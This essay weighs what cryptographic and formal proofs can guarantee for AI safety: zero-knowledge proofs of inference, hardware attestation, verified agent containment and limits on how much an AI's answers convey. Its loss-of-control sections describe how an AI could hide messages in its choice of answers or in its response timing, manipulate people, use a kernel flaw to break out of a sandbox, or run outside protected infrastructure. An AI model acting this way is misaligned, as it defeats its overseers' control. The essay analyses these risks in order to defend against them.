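Cryptography can let users verify a chatbot's computation without knowing which machine ran it. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes every parameter without revealing any. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produces this reply to this prompt. A proof that also reveals nothing about the parameters is called a zero-knowledge proof. The user doesn't have to trust the provider, the chip maker or the data center.

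Checking such a proof can take much less work than rerunning the model. The prover encodes the steps of the calculation as polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the degree is a million and the checker picks from 2 × 10³⁷ points, a false polynomial has less than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing. A memory error that changed the reply would almost certainly make the proof fail.

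These proofs became much more practical in 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presented another system:

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
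|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds of GPU time per 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That figure is lower because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). For Sable, Solberg reports a ratio of 41 to 50, measured against Sable's own software for running the model, and a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

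Users could demand proofs for only a random 1% of replies, after receiving them. If each proof took 50 times as much computing as the reply, this would add only about 50% to the provider's computing bill. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 500 replies would have a 0.7% chance of escaping detection (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

Both new systems prove facts about an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and the order of operations. In Solberg's tests, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A provider can serve the integer version and accept the loss of accuracy, but a proof about that version does not apply to replies from the original.

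Song tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the real floating-point calculation. If a fraction s of the work is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. When s is one half and k is 105, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than a 1 in a trillion chance of escaping detection. But Song's default settings allow a provider to skip just under half of the work every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 checks instead of 105 in each of three categories, and multiplies the proof's overhead by about 6.6.

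Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that it would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits models that anyone can download. FlashProve hides the parameters, and its developers used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound. However, Pogorelec reports that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. FlashProve's users therefore face a version of Dickson's problem inside the software.

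Users who can accept a weaker guarantee can use checks that take much less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, but the checker needs a copy of the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of this kind could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They could show that a company serves the same model that evaluators tested, but not that its chips did no other work. Nor could they show that the model is honest, because nobody can yet specify what honesty means.

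### How much inspection is enough?

Dickson is right that a proof does not identify a physical machine, and Dalrymple and colleagues' "minimal trust" does not extend from certificates to hardware. But a seal can sometimes make continuous inspection unnecessary. Suppose inspectors visit a laboratory on 12 random days a year. If someone tampers with a synthesizer for one day, the inspectors have about a 3% chance of arriving on that day. If the tampering breaks a seal that nobody can restore, the next visit will reveal it, though perhaps weeks later.

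Whether weeks matter depends on how fast the harm happens. An illegal training run that takes six months would still be under way when the inspectors arrived. A synthesizer could have made a dangerous virus long before. The operator's motives matter too, since a hospital wants its pumps to work as specified and a terrorist does not. The need for inspection therefore varies:

| Device | Evidence that ties it to a proof | Inspection needed |
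|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a remote server | Cryptographic proof of each reply | None to identify the model |
| Pump in a hospital | Secure boot and attestation | Occasional, with measurements of the flow |
| Server at a cloud company that its customers trust | Attestation | Occasional audits of the building and its staff |
| Synthesizer in a supervised laboratory | Attestation, seals and records of orders | Occasional, with surprise visits |
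| AI chips in a rival state's data center | Attestation in sealed enclosures, once these can resist a state | Close to continuous until then |
| Drone or synthesizer that an attacker owns | Little that the attacker cannot remove | Continuous, which the attacker won't allow |

*TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organization's endorsement to the chip's attestation for machines in guarded buildings. This is a practical response to the 2025 attacks, but it requires users to trust one more organization.

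Devices are hardest to secure when an attacker has physical control of them. A synthesizer limited to an approved list can block other orders, but its owner can replace the controller and operate the valves directly. Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to ensure that a military can't replace a drone's flexHEG chip during a war. For such devices, proofs and attestation can stop attacks over a network, but protection against the owner depends mainly on restricting who can buy the machine.

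Attestation cannot reveal a machine that its owner has kept secret. A state could let inspectors verify 10,000 chips and train a forbidden model on 10,000 others, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centers.

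## Loss of control: which parts can be proved

A hidden data center is one way people could lose control of AI. Dickson expects proofs to help even less with loss of control than with DNA synthesis, drones and chatbots.

He is right about loss of control as a whole. A proof that no AI will ever escape human control would have to cover everything an AI might say to people, so it would be at least as hard as a proof that a chatbot never misleads anyone. But an AI might need several steps to escape control, and a proof that blocks one necessary step defeats the whole plan. Some of those steps are much easier to describe exactly than harm from a virus or a headline:

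| Part of the problem | A property that engineers can state exactly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI can reach through its software | The agent reads files in only one folder | Faults in the operating system and hardware |
| What it does with permitted access | The agent pays out at most $2,000 a day | Whether the payments are honest |
| How it influences people | The AI's choices convey at most one bit per question | What people do with the answers |
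| AI that runs outside any safeguard | This server gives records only to accounts entitled to them | What the AI does elsewhere |

### Limits on what an agent can reach

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing the next action, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model only produces text, and a separate program, the agent framework, turns that text into actions. The framework is ordinary software, so engineers can verify it even though nobody can verify the model.

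Moon and Varshney (2026) did this for PocketFlow, a very small framework, in *Containment Verification*. They believe theirs is the first such proof for any agent framework. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The proof replaces the AI with a procedure that has no code, and Dafny must allow for any action it might return. The result therefore holds however capable the AI is and whatever it is trying to do.

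The policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Write a short, abstract description of the framework, including the policy.
2. Prove that the description obeys the policy at the start and after every possible action, and so forever.
3. Write a detailed model of the framework, and prove that each of its steps matches a step of the short description when both receive the same action.
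4. Conclude that the detailed model obeys the policy too, since any violation would have a matching violation in the description.

Suppose the agent may read only from a folder called "reports", and the AI asks for a file in "payroll". The framework rejects the request, and would do so even if the AI were superintelligent.

The argument has the same form as the one for the water tank, where the model had to include every real behavior. That was an empirical claim about water, but engineers can prove most of the corresponding claim here because the framework is a program.

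Dafny translates the verified code into Python, and the guarantee applies to the running agent only if everything the agent can do passes through that code. This condition still has to be assumed, because a fault in Python or the operating system could give the agent another way to act. The trusted base also includes the policy, Dafny itself and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into one of the permitted types of action. The proof doesn't cover timing, side channels (information that leaks through physical effects such as power use), programs that run in parallel, or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces.

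The PocketFlow interface that Moon and Varshney verified has only four types of action. Commercial frameworks offer many more, and they leave those to future work. The number of types matters less than what each one allows. If one permitted action is "run any command", the agent can do almost anything while the framework complies perfectly with its policy. The guarantee is strong only if designers give agents narrow tools, but much of the commercial appeal of agents comes from broad ones.

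### An empty rule that passed every check

AI did much of the proof work. Two Claude models read the framework's code, wrote the specification and the detailed model, and repaired failed proofs. An AI that can see the code may write a "specification" that merely describes what the code already does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code during the step that wrote the safety property. They also required each specification to pass three checks before the final proof attempt:

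- Dafny must accept it as well-formed within 30 seconds.
- The proof must fail when a program strips out its main supporting argument.
- The proof must fail when an AI deliberately inserts a plausible modeling mistake.

They tested the system on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers. They ran it twice on each agent, once with the code hidden and once with it visible for comparison. Every specification passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through an agent. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

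One of the proofs was partly empty. The rules came from a template designed for agents like the file reader, which did not cover some of what the document agent did. When the AI could see the code, it noticed the mismatch and left the corresponding field blank. A rule about every item in a list is true if the list is always empty, so the proof succeeded even though nothing restricted that part of the agent's behavior. When the AI could not see the code, it used a field from the template as a stand-in, which gave the rule some content.

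Moon and Varshney found this only because they compared the two versions. They also propose checking that each rule applies to something the agent can do. That should catch blank fields, but it would not catch a rule that someone forgot to write.

### Harm within the permissions

An agent is of little use to an accounts department if it can't make payments. But once the policy allows payments, the framework permits dishonest ones as well as honest ones.

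Engineers can still prove a limit on the damage. If the framework caps payments at $100 each and 20 a day, an agent can lose at most $2,000 a day, whatever its reasons. They could also prove that deleted files stay recoverable for a month. Neither proof requires defining fraud or bad intent. But such limits also make an agent less useful, since one with a $100 limit can't pay a company's $50,000 invoices.

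Omohundro lists ten ways criminals or hostile AI systems could exploit self-driving cars, including deliberate crashes, blocked roads, stolen cargo and illegal deliveries. He expects gatekeepers between the AI and the car's controls to enforce simple, precise safety rules. A rule about following distance would prevent some of the crashes but, like a drone's geofence, would not stop illegal cargo.

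The same difficulty arises when an agent is allowed to write and run programs. A critic of Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that even a very cautious world model would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw, or else block all code. Omohundro would instead require a proof with each program. This works for proving that a program sorts a list, but not for proving that it harms no other system.

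Someone also has to choose the permissions before engineers can prove that software enforces them. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance, six places above formal verification. That order seems right, because a proof that an agent stays within badly chosen permissions is of little use.

### One bit per question

Even an AI with no tools can act through its answers, by hiding a message in its choice among valid solutions or by favoring a bridge design with a hidden weakness. Ammann's remedy, a proof that the answer is the only valid one, can be written as follows for an answer a and a specification S:

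S(a), and for every b, if S(b) then b = a.

The first part is that the answer is correct, and the second is that it is the only correct answer. If someone asks for the two prime numbers whose product is 3,233, smaller one first, the only correct answer is 53 and 61. The AI can give that answer or decline. A choice among k options conveys at most log₂ k bits of information, so the AI's choice between these two conveys at most one bit.

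Over 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of answering and declining, so the AI can convey at most 1,000 bits. At 5 bits per character, that is enough for 200 characters, or about two sentences. The operators can lower the limit by shutting the AI down the tenth time it declines. That leaves about 2.7 × 10²³ patterns, or 78 bits, which is enough for 15 characters. But an AI may also decline because it can't find a proof, so the shutdown rule works only for questions that it can nearly always answer.

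The limit applies to the AI's choices, not to the effects of a correct answer. If someone asks for a molecule with a certain dangerous property and only one exists, the answer can still be dangerous even though the AI had no other correct answer to choose. Safety therefore depends heavily on who writes the questions. If the operators let the AI pick the next question from a list of 1,024, each pick conveys up to 10 more bits and gives the AI some influence over what people learn.

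A participant in the discussion of Ammann's post noted that an AI might reveal information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. If an observer could distinguish 1,023 arrival times, each question would have 1,024 possible outcomes, counting a refusal, and the total for 1,000 questions would rise from 1,000 bits to 10,000. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would close the timing leak. Only the checker should see the proofs, because one theorem can have many proofs and a person who reads them receives more than one bit.

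A more serious limitation is that few useful tasks have exactly one right answer. For example, renaming a variable in a correct program gives another correct program. Engineers could ask for the alphabetically first correct program, which is unique, but the AI would then have to prove that every earlier program is wrong. That is usually far harder than proving that one program is right. One commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work has only one right answer. The fraction is probably small, since most designs, plans and documents have many acceptable variants.

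Ammann allows for a weaker version that limits the entropy of the AI's choice, a measure of how much information the choice conveys on average. Entropy depends on how often the AI would pick each solution, which nobody can prove for a hostile AI. The number of valid solutions is easier to use because it depends only on the question. If there are k valid solutions, the AI conveys at most log₂(k + 1) bits, counting the option to decline. For 1,023 solutions, that is 10 bits. A program with 1,000 independent yes-or-no details that don't affect its correctness could convey as much as the answers to 1,000 questions that each have only one valid solution.

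Software could remove some of this freedom by standardizing names and layout before anyone uses the program. When a task has only a few valid solutions, the operators could ask for a list of all of them, with a proof that none is missing, and let the gatekeeper choose one at random. If the order of the list is fixed, the list is itself a unique answer, so the AI again controls only one bit.

Another defender of the approach hoped to reduce hidden messages by penalizing complicated solutions during training, along with any bias in choosing among equally complicated ones. The defender wanted to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. A critic replied that an AI can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and correctly added that an experiment that finds no problem doesn't guarantee that there is none. A training penalty changes a model's tendencies but doesn't limit what it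 can do, as the count of valid solutions does.

### A model of human psychology

Ammann intends guaranteed safe AI partly for systems that may be unsafe for people to talk to, because they could model and exploit human psychology. The commenter who had asked about economic value supported formal verification and had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, but strongly expected the approach to fail here. The commenter asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or of a specification under which an AI would not exploit it.

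A sound overapproximation of human psychology would have to include every real person's reaction to every message, just as the water tank's range of inflows had to include the real one. The safest choice is to include every possible reaction, but then no message would pass verification. Excluding a reaction would require showing that a given message never leads anyone to react that way, and experiments on some people can't establish this for everyone.

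Another participant tried to answer the challenge by limiting how much information people get from the AI. The proposal assumes that no message shorter than N bits can take control of a person's mind, and it lets people use the AI at most N times, for one bit each time. It has the right form because it requires no theory of how persuasion works. It also connects the uniqueness argument to a claim about people.

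But nobody knows a safe value for N, as the participant acknowledged. The safe value would depend on the time period, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. If several AI systems worked together, the limit would have to cover all of them. Drugs and disease also affect the mind, so the limit on messages would also need proofs about the physical environment.

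Limiting a message's length also doesn't restrict what the message can mean. One bit is enough to tell a depositor whether a bank is about to fail, and what the depositor does next depends on the question and on circumstances outside the message. N might therefore have to be zero to rule out every harmful reaction.

The defender who proposed the training experiment argued instead that, until someone solves the problem of giving AI the right values, very capable systems should affect people's minds only by achieving agreed goals in the world. For example, an AI could improve a factory but not chat with its workers. The defender thought such uses could still transform the economy. The critic answered that this restriction only forces a malicious superintelligence to manipulate people indirectly. People would see the improved factory, and its design might influence them in ways nobody had anticipated.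 The critic also doubted that an AI's output could be helpful in unexpected ways but never harmful in unexpected ways.

Engineers can prove that an AI's output goes only to a machine, or that people receive no more than a certain number of bits, but not what a message will do to the person who reads it, for the same reason they can't prove a chatbot's answer harmless. Dickson's step from simple threats to loss of control holds up best here. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude deception and manipulation from what their method can prove.

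### AI outside the safeguards

These limits apply only to an AI that someone has confined within them. In the debate over Dickson's essay, a commenter objected that an AI hostile to people could act outside protected infrastructure and build up its own resources, so protecting that infrastructure would be a partial solution at best. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI was potentially a huge problem. He said he had designs for an end state that would guarantee peace and abundance, but that they required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. He expected the period before that end state to be the riskiest.

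Proving that every AI runs on approved hardware would require a complete list of the world's computers. If a million machines could run a dangerous model and 99% of them joined the system, 10,000 would remain outside it. ARIA has concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than it had hoped.

For the transition, Omohundro suggested networks of sensors with a proof that they transmit only when they detect a specified situation. Rival states might accept such sensors even if they would refuse ordinary surveillance. Engineers could plausibly prove this property of a sensor's software. The proof would not show that the sensors are in the right places or would recognize a hidden AI project. Omohundro also said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

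Punishment is unlikely to solve this problem. Omohundro points out that fines and prison deter people because people care about avoiding them, but someone could release AI agents anonymously, leaving nobody to punish. He therefore wants ways to trace where an AI came from and infrastructure that even malicious AI can't misuse.

### Which proof would have stopped a break-in?

Copy Fail, a security flaw in the Linux kernel that researchers disclosed in 2026, had existed for nearly a decade. It allowed a program to gain permissions that nobody had given it. An AI agent in a sandbox that relied on the kernel could have used such a flaw to get more control of the machine than its operators intended. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail as a warning about ordinary sandboxes.

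This would not have happened if Linux had ensured that no program gains a permission unless someone entitled to grant it has done so. The seL4 developers have proved properties of this kind for their kernel, but Linux is thousands of times as long, and nobody has proved this one for Linux as a whole. A verified agent framework could also have helped by preventing the agent from running its own code and so from reaching the fault. But the framework would have made no difference if one of its approved tools ran any program the agent wrote.

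Copy Fail was a fault in the machine that an agent might run on. Now suppose an agent is collecting health statistics on the internet and breaks into a government data portal. Engineers might have proved any of the first three properties below:

| Property | Would it have stopped the break-in? |
|---|---|
| The agent contacts only addresses on an approved list | Yes, unless the portal was on the list |
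| The portal gives a record only to an account entitled to see it | Yes, unless the agent used such an account |
| The portal's software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't | Only if the agent relied on that kind of fault |
| The agent never does anything its owner would object to | Yes, but nobody can state this formally |

The approved list is the simplest of these, but it would make the agent much less useful for research, because people often don't know in advance which sites they will need. It also depends on the agent's operator. The government can't verify the framework of every agent that might visit its portal, but it can verify the portal. That proof would hold even against an agent whose operator had used no safeguards.
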